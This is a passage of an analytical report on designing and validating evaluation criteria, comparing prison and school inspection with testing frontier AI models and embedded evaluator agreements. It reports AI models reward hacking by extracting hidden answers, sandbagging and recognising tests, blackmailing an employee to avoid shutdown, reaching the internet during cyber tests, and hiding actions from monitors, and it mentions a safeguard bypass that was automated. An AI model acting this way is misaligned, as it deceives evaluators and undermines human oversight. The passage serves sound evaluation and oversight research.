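The main drawback of publishing criteria is that operators can prepare for them, though often that is the purpose. A prison improves when it buys lockable cupboards because they are on the list. But staff might answer bells promptly only in the week of an inspection, which is one reason inspectors arrive unannounced.

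Whether preparation does any harm depends on which of three things the operator knows: the criterion, the method of checking it, or the test items (the particular questions, cells or tasks the evaluator uses). The prison method in this table is invented, and the AI examples continue the cyber case.

| | Prison | AI model | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Staff answer an emergency cell bell within five minutes | At most 1% of novices can use the model to break into a small firm's network | Yes, with the reasons for the threshold |
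| Method | Inspectors arrive unannounced and time the response | 300 novices get two weeks with the released model | Yes, but vary some conditions at random |
| Test items | Which cells, at what time of night | The copied network, its weak points and passwords | Only after the evaluator retires them |

Volkswagen knew all three when it cheated on American emissions tests for its diesel cars. Regulators had published their limit for nitrogen oxides, the laboratory procedure and the exact pattern of speeds a car would follow on the rollers. Volkswagen's software recognised the procedure from signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position, then switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software when the US Environmental Protection Agency exposed the fraud in September 2015.

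The weak point was the test method, not the published limit. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by applying the same limit with a different method. They put portable equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, far exceeded the limit, while the third generally met it. Since 2017 the European Union has also required new car models to pass a road test whose route and traffic vary within published bounds. Manufacturers therefore know what their cars have to achieve but can't program them for one particular drive.

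AI developers can get a similar advantage unintentionally through contamination, which happens when test items or their answers end up in a model's training data, for example because someone posted them online. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested for this using SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real faults from open-source software projects. It gave models only the written description of each fault, without the code, and asked which file needed repair. The best result was 76% on the benchmark, compared with at most 53% on faults from projects outside it. Part of the gap may come from general familiarity with well-known projects rather than memory of the test. Either way, a model will probably do worse on a firm's private code than its benchmark score suggests.

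Leaked hacking tasks, with their solutions, can make a model look more dangerous than it is, while leaked prompts for testing safeguards can make it look safer. Suppose an evaluator has 200 prompts that try to trick a model into helping with an attack, and 100 of them have leaked. The model refuses 99 of the leaked prompts and 80 of the rest. Its overall refusal rate is 179 / 200 = 89.5%, so attacks seem to succeed about one time in ten, but an attacker with new prompts would succeed one time in five.

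### What to hold back, and who checks it

A sensible rule is to publish everything operators need to comply with the criteria and critics need to challenge them, and to withhold only what would let an operator pass without complying. For an AI test, that means publishing the criterion, the threshold, the reasons, the general method and a few sample items written for publication. The evaluator keeps the live items private until it stops using them, then publishes them unless they would help someone do harm.

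A second evaluator, such as a government institute, should then see the withheld items, try some of them and confirm that they match the published criterion. Neither the company nor the first evaluator should choose or pay the second. The second evaluator should also run a few tests of its own design, since the road tests revealed what a repeat of the laboratory test would have missed.

Evaluators can also protect themselves against suspicion that they swapped in easier items after seeing the results. Before the test, they can publish a digital fingerprint of the file of items, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When they later release the items, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches the published one.

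One argument for more secrecy is that a company that knows a trial lasts two weeks needs safeguards that last only two weeks. After the Volkswagen scandal, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would add new tests but declined to describe them. Another argument is that in biology, a good test question about making a virus more dangerous may itself be dangerous to publish. But a company that knows nothing about the method can't show that the test was unfair, for instance because every password on the copied network was "password". Varying the length of the trial between, say, two and six weeks would deal with the problem of short-lived safeguards without hiding the method.

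Advocates of openness can point out that errors last longest in tests that few people examine. Outsiders can find a fault such as a missing file only if they have the tasks. Researchers without much money can also reuse a public test. Secrecy is also often incomplete, because an evaluator who runs a test through the company's own service sends the company every prompt. These are strong reasons to keep research benchmarks open. When a release depends on the result, the risk of a leak matters more, and the evaluator should get a written promise that the company will not keep the prompts or train on them. Even perfect secrecy would not help against a model that can recognise a test from its general style.

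### Editions and comparisons

Criteria change for good reasons. New Zealand's Office of the Inspectorate, for example, published version 3.2 of its *Inspection Standards* (2026) in June 2026. An evaluator that faults companies for quietly changing their rules should not quietly change its own criteria. Every edition needs a number, a publication date and an effective date, and old editions should stay available.

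Operators also need notice of new criteria. According to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Men's prison Expectations*, the inspectorate published the current English edition in September 2023 and began using it in October. A month gives a governor enough time to read the document, but not to repair a wing. If a new criterion requires building work, or a new kind of safeguard in an AI model, the evaluator could report on it for a year before counting it toward the grade.

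Revised criteria should be published with the reasons for the changes. For the same edition, HM Inspectorate of Prisons listed the sections it had altered substantially and often gave the source of the changes. The section on fair treatment, for example, drew on its study of black prisoners' experiences. A list of changes to each criterion would be more useful, because criteria can be renumbered between editions, and a reader who matched them by number would then be comparing different subjects. The expectation on clean and decent living conditions was number 24 in 2017 and number 27 in 2023, and the one on authority for segregation went from 9 to 13.

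Comparing grades from different years is harder. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HM Chief Inspector of Prisons for England and Wales Annual Report 2017–18* (2018) described the results for respect as slightly better than the year before. It first reported that 66% of the prisons inspected had earned one of the top two grades, then corrected the figure to 59%. The inspectorate had issued its new criteria in July 2017, so a difference between the two years could reflect better prisons, a different selection of prisons or different criteria.

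The most reliable remedy is to judge the same evidence by both editions of the criteria for a while. Suppose 12 of 20 prisons pass under the old edition, and inspectors find that only 10 would have passed under the new one. The next year, 11 pass under the new edition. The published figure has fallen from 12 to 11, even though the number that meet the new criteria has risen from 10 to 11.

The evaluator can rerun an older AI model on the new test if the company still makes that model available. The evaluator can also reuse a set of private tasks from the previous edition if they have not leaked. If neither is possible, it should compare only the criteria whose wording and tests have not changed, and mark a break in any chart of the overall results.

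## Testing whether the criteria work

Judging the same evidence by two editions of a set of criteria shows how much the editions differ, but both could give the wrong answer. People who write new criteria should try them on cases and check the results before anyone relies on them. The easiest thing to check is reliability, meaning whether different evaluators reach the same result. If a prison's grade depends on which inspector visited, readers learn little about the prison from that grade.

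### Agreement and chance

In an invented example, two inspectors judge the same 100 cases. They agree on 80% of them, passing 70 and failing 10. They disagree on the other 20, where each passes 10 that the other fails.

But each of them passes 80 cases in total. If each had handed out 80 passes at random, without looking at the evidence, both would have passed a case 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and both would have failed it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They would have agreed on 68% of cases by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for luck, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

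kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low kappa here reflects a real problem for the operators, because each inspector failed 20 cases and the other confirmed only half of those failures. An operator who fails with one inspector therefore has an even chance of failing with the other.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the inspectors had both passed 40 cases, both failed 40 and split on 20 as before, they would still have agreed on 80%, but kappa would be 0.6. If they had both passed 94 cases and each failed three that the other passed, they would have agreed on 94%, but kappa would be slightly below zero because they never agreed on a failure. A trial made up almost entirely of well-run prisons or harmless models is therefore close to useless. It needs plenty of cases near and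 below the threshold.

The same problem arises when evaluators use one AI model to grade another's answers. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic recommended checking such graders against human experts. If experts find 50 harmful answers among 1,000, a grader that marks every answer harmless will agree with them 95% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

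### Two inspectors in one school

In 2015 and 2016, Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, sent pairs of inspectors to inspect the same school on the same day. The experiment, described in Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017), used short inspections, which are one-day visits to schools already rated good. The inspector decides whether the school is still good or needs a full inspection, either because it may be outstanding or because there is too little evidence that it is still good.

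The lead inspector ran the visit as usual. The second inspector followed their own lines of enquiry and gave way to the lead whenever both needed the same person or lesson. Both attended the opening meeting with the headteacher, where the lead inspector spoke for both. After that they were supposed to stay apart, and each emailed a decision to the regional office before they could compare notes.

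The two inspectors at each school agreed in 22 of 24 schools. Ofsted calculated a weighted kappa of 0.795, a measure of agreement that counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two decisions are. It had already chosen 0.7 as a sign of high agreement, based on research on exam marking and classroom observation. At one of the two schools where the inspectors disagreed, both had heard the same presentation from the school's leaders, but one thought the school might be outstanding and the other doubted that it was still good.

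Even kappa depends on what counts as agreement. An ordinary kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, is about 0.85 when calculated from the study's table of results. If the only question is whether the school needed a full inspection, the pair just described agreed, and kappa rises to about 0.92. All three figures come from the same 24 schools, so evaluators should choose their measure before they see the data.

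The study was also small. It covered 24 schools instead of the 80 or so Ofsted had wanted, because headteachers could opt out and regional offices often had no second inspector to spare. With a sample that size, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 99%. Independent observers attended only four visits, and at one of them the inspectors carried out activities together and talked before deciding.

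Tes pointed out that the result applied only to larger primary schools and to pairs of Her Majesty's Inspectors. Schools worried more about the inspectors Ofsted hires on contract. In Schools Week's *Ofsted’s worrying reliability findings won’t comfort heads*, the director of the think tank EDSK cited research in which two people observing the same lesson were likely to judge it differently in up to 50% of cases.

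Ofsted's inspectors also differed more early in the day, and their views converged as they talked to more people and saw more lessons. A verdict based on a full day's evidence can be fairly reliable even if a judgement from any one piece of it is not, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. An evaluator who plans to publish a separate grade for every criterion should test those grades too.

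### Ten extracts from hospital reports

A study of hospital inspection found that inspectors can agree on how bad something is and still disagree on which criterion it belongs to. In 2014 the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals in England, was trying out a new system in which inspectors rated services from inadequate to outstanding in five areas: safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership. For the study, *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?* (Boyd, Addicott and colleagues, 2016), 286 members of the inspection teams read ten short extracts from earlier reports and chose an area and a rating for each.

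The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but can handle many raters. They then used the answers to simulate groups that decided by majority vote.

| | Individuals | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Choice of area | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Inspectors could understandably disagree about the area. One noted that a hospital without interpreters is less safe, because doctors may misunderstand a patient, but that providing interpreters also responds to patients' needs. If one team lowers the safety rating for this and another lowers the responsiveness rating, two hospitals with the same problem get different reports. Criteria for AI have similar overlaps. When someone tricks a chatbot into revealing a customer's address, one evaluator may call it a security failure and another a privacy failure. The drafter should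 decide which criterion covers it, or give a rule for deciding.

Larger groups help when most inspectors lean the same way. If 70% of inspectors would rate a service good, a majority of a five-person panel will do so about 84% of the time. But one extract divided the respondents almost evenly, with 51% choosing "requires improvement" and 48% choosing "good". In cases like that, the majority view of five inspectors would be hardly more predictable than the view of one, so the criterion should be reworded rather than the panel enlarged.

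Experience also did not reliably produce agreement, and in some cases more experienced inspectors disagreed more. An interviewee described a real inspection in which a junior doctor could not see how a department could be good after three serious preventable incidents in six months, while senior colleagues were impressed by what the department had done to prevent another. The Commission's policy was to rate current quality rather than recent action, but some inspectors did not follow it. Drafters can prevent some of these disputes by putting a rule like that in the criterion itself, with an example.

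The respondents read extracts alone, outside a hospital and without discussing them with colleagues, so the figures may not carry over to published ratings. The researchers also warn that one or two of the 40 ratings from a typical hospital inspection may be questionable, even if each is very reliable. The method for combining ratings therefore shouldn't let one or two change the overall result.

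More detailed criteria don't always make inspectors more consistent. Boyd and colleagues cite research in which Dutch inspectors interpreted criteria very differently, whether the criteria were loose or highly structured. Detail can also make an inspection less informative. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) concedes that inspectors would agree more often if they only asked a standard list of yes-or-no questions, but few people would think that a good way to judge education. Two inspectors could agree that a school has a written policy on bullying without learning whether children are being bullied.

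### Five hazards in AI tests

That is a problem of validity, which is how well a test measures what its users think it measures. AI tests can fail at this in some unusual ways, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists five hazards that evaluators should check for and report. The table applies them to the invented cyber case, in which a model solved 45 of 100 hacking tasks.

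| Hazard | What it could look like | Effect on the score | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model finds a file with the answer and copies it | Too high | Read the logs of successful runs |
| Refusals | The model declines a task it could do | Too low | Count refusals, then retest without safeguards |
| Contamination | The solution was in the model's training data | Too high | Compare with new, private tasks |
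| Broken problems | A task can't be solved because a file is missing | Usually too low | Have a person solve every task |
| Sandbagging | The model recognises the test and fails on purpose | Too low | Read the model's reasoning, and vary what it stands to lose |

The hazards can cancel out, which makes them harder to notice. If the model copied five answers and refused five tasks it could have solved, the score of 45 would be right by accident and would change if the evaluator fixed only one of the problems.

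OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, but much of its advice to evaluators goes against that interest. It urges them to look for refusals and sandbagging, and correcting for either makes a model look more capable and so more dangerous. Other advice suits the company better. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, its own coding tool, and cautions that giving an attacker too large a budget will overstate the danger. Both points are defensible, but an evaluator can adopt OpenAI's list of hazards and still choose the tools and budget independently.

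### One model, three scores

How evaluators treat cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers threw out successes that came from reward hacking, according to OpenAI.

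The spread was far greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. On its standard setup, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than with any earlier public model. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its draft submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
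|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals may well be right, but it came from other benchmark scores and the general trend, not from the test METR had set out to run.

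Each rule has some merit. A model that copies an answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success is hard to defend in a test of programming. But counting it as a failure underrates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, which it may have been able to do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, though that rule seems neutral.

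The usual rule of marking cheating as a failure could be wrong for a hacking test. A model that breaks out of its assigned task to steal the answer file has demonstrated a skill the test was supposed to detect, so marking it as a failure would give the more dangerous behaviour a lower score. It would be better to report cheating separately, and to run further tests after a serious break-in of this kind, whatever the score.

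A criterion that requires a model to stay below a 20-hour time horizon should also name the rule to use, because GPT-5.6 Sol passes under one rule and fails under two others. If two reasonable rules give different verdicts, the finding should be that the test was inconclusive.

### Budgets and broken tests

A model's score also depends on how much work it may do, which is often set as a number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI reports that when the UK AI Security Institute raised the token budget in a test of simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. A gain of 12% would lift the model in the cyber case from 45 tasks to the company's threshold of 50. A score from a test like this is a lower bound on what the model can do, and a criterion that doesn't state the budget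 lets the company choose a small one.

The right budget depends on the attacker. A model that breaks into a network in only 5% of attempts could still be useful to a thief if each attempt costs $20, because a break-in would take about 20 attempts, or $400. OpenAI recommends that reports consider this expected cost where testers can measure success over repeated attempts.

Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. The Institute's specialists found one method for bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a tool that applied the method automatically. A trial in which novices only typed their own prompts would have missed this, even though an expert could give such a tool to thousands of novices.

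Faulty tasks can survive careful checking. SWE-bench Verified, the public set of software faults discussed earlier, is called "Verified" because developers had screened its problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so small differences between high scores meant little. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

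OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but these were problems that models had failed, so the same rate shouldn't be assumed for the rest. Auditing failed problems is still a good method for any evaluator with limited time. Tasks that every strong model fails are either very hard or broken, and a person can usually find out which in an afternoon.

### What the score stands for

A test can avoid all five hazards and still measure the wrong thing. Refusal rates are a common example. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect refusal score, but it also turns away a person in crisis who needed to be directed to help. In its November post, Anthropic called this a failure in itself, as Ryan reports, and recommended measuring how often models reject harmless requests as well as how often they comply with harmful ones. It also advised testing longer conversations,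 since a model that responds well to the first message may give in by the fifth.

Asking a model what it would do is another weak substitute. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise the standard method of describing a hypothetical situation to a language model and recording its answer. The models in these tests usually lack the tools they would have in real use. The evidence is similar to what a prison inspector would get by asking officers how quickly they answer cell bells, without ever pressing one.

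*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores for a model's outputs don't establish how a product built on that model will behave. But Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system, and from a system to several AI agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result. An evaluator who tests under conditions closer to real use may therefore have to accept less reliable scores or pay for many more runs.

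Drafters can at least claim no more than the test shows. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* objects to companies that test a model on multiple-choice science questions and then announce that it can reason. Similarly, a test can support the claim that no novice broke into a copy of a small firm's network in two weeks, but not the broader claim that the model is safe.

### Planted faults

Evaluators usually learn about the faults they find but not the ones they miss. One way to estimate how many they miss is to hide known faults among ordinary cases, keep the list secret from the evaluators, and count how many they catch. In 2015 the American press reported on a leaked account of such a test at airports, in which undercover investigators got banned items past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

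An inspectorate could add invented files to a training exercise, such as a segregation record that a manager had signed two days late, and see whether inspectors noticed. Nobody should plant real ill-treatment in a prison for such a test.

For AI, researchers can deliberately train a fault into a model. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to secretly exploit known flaws in the systems that rate AI answers, and four teams tried to discover what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could prompt the model but not access its internal workings or training data, failed. Four teams are too few to support a statistical conclusion, but the result is consistent with the argument that evaluators need deep access. In October 2026, OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents in which AI agents tried to evade or disable them, according to Business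 Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

How reassuring a clean result should be depends on the share of planted faults that evaluators catch. If 100 of 2,000 models (5%) have a serious hidden fault, and the test raises a false alarm on 10% of the 1,900 sound models, then 1,710 sound models get a clean result.

| | Catches 60% of faults | Catches 95% of faults |
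|---|---|---|
| Faulty models with a clean result | 40 | 5 |
| All models with a clean result | 1,750 | 1,715 |
| Chance that a model with a clean result is faulty | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Chance that a model with an alarm is faulty | 24% | 33% |

A clean result from the weaker test lowers the risk from 5% to 2.3%, while one from the better test lowers it to about 0.3%. Most alarms from either test are false, so an alarm should lead to an investigation rather than a verdict.

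All of this depends on the planted faults being about as hard to find as real ones. If the planter chooses obvious faults, a test that catches 95% of them may catch far fewer in practice. In the worst case, a faulty model always detects the test and behaves perfectly during it. Sound models are still wrongly flagged 10% of the time, while faulty ones are never flagged, so a clean result raises the chance that a model is faulty from 5% to 5.5%.

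METR had a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's visible cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. If future models show far less of such behavior, METR could become more concerned, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders can't check for this in an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the company's systems.

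Some evidence already suggests that models notice tests. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, then looked for deliberate underperformance. According to OpenAI, the model kept answering correctly. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model knew it was in an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic allows that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

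### Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour

Some evaluators build elaborate scenarios to tempt a model into misbehaving. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4 read emails showing that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair.

Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the backlash against scheming evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute complained that many of these studies relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. It compared them to 1970s research that read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language. Critics of the blackmail study objected that the researchers set out to produce blackmail and kept adjusting the scenario until they got it.

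Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, didn't deny this. If a model proposed emailing the chief executive instead, the researchers added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. He said the purpose was to show people what the risks look like. That is a fair defence of a demonstration. An engineer who bends a beam until it breaks learns something about it, even if no building will load it that way.

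The blackmail study gives weak support for a pass mark. It established that the model could resort to blackmail, but an evaluator judging a release also needs to know how often this would happen in ordinary use and what causes it. A control in which nobody planned to shut the model down would help identify the cause. If the model threatened the employee just as often, self-preservation would be the wrong explanation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of this kind need stronger evidence before critical safety decisions rest on them.

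The critics' argument also has a limit, because a rare failure may appear only under pressure, and an evaluator who refuses to apply pressure will miss it. A reasonable compromise is to use provocative scenarios to find possible faults, then measure each fault in a separate test with a control and a fixed number of runs.

### A trial plan

The Canberra inspectors revised their criteria after the first real visit, but operators will object less if evaluators find the worst problems in a trial. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. Evaluators can avoid the same criticism by writing down, before the trial, which results would make them stop. The figures in this plan are starting points, and criteria with more serious consequences should have stricter ones.

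| Trial | How to run it | Result that should stop use |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Six evaluators separately judge 40 files, at least half of them near or below the threshold | Average kappa between pairs is still below 0.7 after one rewrite |
| Paired evaluations | Two teams assess the same operator or model and submit verdicts before they talk | The teams reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence |
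| Scoring rules | Score the same runs under each reasonable rule for cheating, refusals and broken tasks | The verdict depends on the rule |
| Larger budget | Repeat the test with as much computing as a realistic attacker could afford | A model that had passed now fails |
| Planted faults | Hide 29 known faults among sound cases | Evaluators miss any of them |
| False alarms | Count how many of the sound cases evaluators flag | More than 10% |

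Finding all 29 planted faults would give 95% confidence that the evaluators catch at least 90% of faults like these. Planting ten would give much weaker evidence, because evaluators who catch only three-quarters of faults would still find all ten about one time in 18.

The evaluators should practise on one set of tasks and run the trial on another. An older procedure from METR (2024) is useful for deciding which failed runs to count. Evaluators may fix some failures and rerun the task, but they must summarise what happened and why for every failure that remains. A third party can then read the transcripts and check that the evaluators followed the procedure, which makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

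If a criterion's result falls in the last column, evaluators should not use that criterion for verdicts, though they can still report what they observed. They then rewrite the criterion and repeat the trial with new cases. If only one criterion fails, they can still use the others unless the overall grade depends on the failed one.

All trials with AI models should stop immediately if a model acts outside the test environment. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cyber tests that two outside partners ran with reduced safeguards. After similar incidents, Anthropic hardened its own test environments and temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access. Before the first run, someone who did not build the environment should try to break out of it.

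## Agreeing the scope and reporting the verdict at a frontier AI company

After a criterion passes its trials, the evaluator and the company still have to include it in the contract. Before work starts, they agree on which models the evaluator will examine, for how long, with what evidence and for which readers. Any of these terms can exclude a criterion even if nobody objects to it.

Suppose the company in the cyber case hires an evaluator to "confirm that the release followed the safety framework". The trial with 300 novices is then out of scope, and the evaluator can reach only a compliance verdict. A broader contract could have the same result. If the work has to finish in ten days, there isn't time to give the novices two weeks. If the company chooses whom the evaluator interviews, the engineer who objected to the 50% line may not be included.

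The contract also determines who learns the result. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed this in the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

### Promises and contracts in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the companies promised evaluators much wider access. Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. The case for embedding evaluators is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.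 Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and an outsider who can only send prompts to the model cannot check those.

The White House accord, which followed on 29 September, is less demanding. The one-page, voluntary document encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC (2026). A company could satisfy that wording by hiring either an accounting firm to read board minutes or a laboratory to attack its models for a year.

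In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In October, Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team of six can do more than sample the company's output. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that the team will spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents.

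OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
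| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the most freedom to choose its methods, because it sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire's work looks more like what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, where an outsider contributes expertise but does not make a judgment.

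thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The first phase will therefore produce no general verdict on OpenAI's compliance, however good the research is. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer to one, because it is meant to cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

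### Four claims that Apollo wrote first

Apollo's pilot concerns subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (1 October 2026) lists four claims that Apollo thinks any developer must be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no propensity for it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that someone would notice if a model reasoned about it.

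Just over six weeks later, nearly the same four claims became the scope of the pilot. The criteria therefore came from the evaluator, who published them before the company agreed to them. This puts Apollo in a much stronger position than a reviewer who has only the company's framework. But OpenAI had a say in which models and periods the claims cover, and a claim can be true of the listed models but false of another model.

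The wording of two claims also changed slightly. Apollo's original second claim was about the model's propensity, while OpenAI's version says that strong evaluations "do not elicit subversion". A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could satisfy the new wording but not the old. In the fourth claim, "would be detected" became "would be detectable". Suspicious reasoning in a log that nobody reads is detectable but not detected. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also uses the weaker word, though OpenAI has said separately that Apollo will assess whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour. The difference may not matter in practice, but readers of the final reports should check which version Apollo tested.

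The third claim has the clearest threshold, since one attempt would refute it, but it's nearly impossible to confirm. Suppose evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and find no attempt (the numbers are invented). They can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the records contain one. If the company has ten million records, almost 10,000 of them could still contain an attempt. Automated searches can cover far more records, but the verdict then depends on how many attempts they miss. An honest report would avoid the word "never" and give the share of records searched and the estimated miss rate.

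### What OpenAI may withhold

Apollo can ask for code, datasets, training records and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because they look bad, but it may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These reasons could justify withholding a great deal at a company whose main asset is its code, so much depends on who decides disputed cases. OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for resolving disputes.

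Conversations with staff have tighter rules. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If the logs were missing and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

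Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. They will include Apollo's methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes that withholding evidence could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

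The best feature of the agreement is Apollo's right to describe its own limits, which it calls "meta-transparency". METR and Redwood Research had less of this right that summer, when each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to examine its monitoring. They found, among other things, a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers therefore can't tell whether a missing topic was harmless, secret or never examined.

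Critics measure the pilots against Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said staff interviews "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Companies also fear that an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival. This is a fair reason to require supervised laptops, but a weak one for letting the company choose which employees may speak to assessors.

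Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what is investigated. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) That standard is sound for a regulator's investigation, but no evaluator in this case has a regulator's powers. The practical choice is between a limited investigation and none, and a limited one is worth having if the report discloses the limits.

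### Principles and their gaps

Four sets of principles appeared in the last two weeks of September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, was published on 18 September. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* followed on 21 September and covers seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. OpenAI published its principles on 22 September and Apollo Research on 30 September. The table compares them with two of the resulting contracts. A dash means only that the table records no rule.

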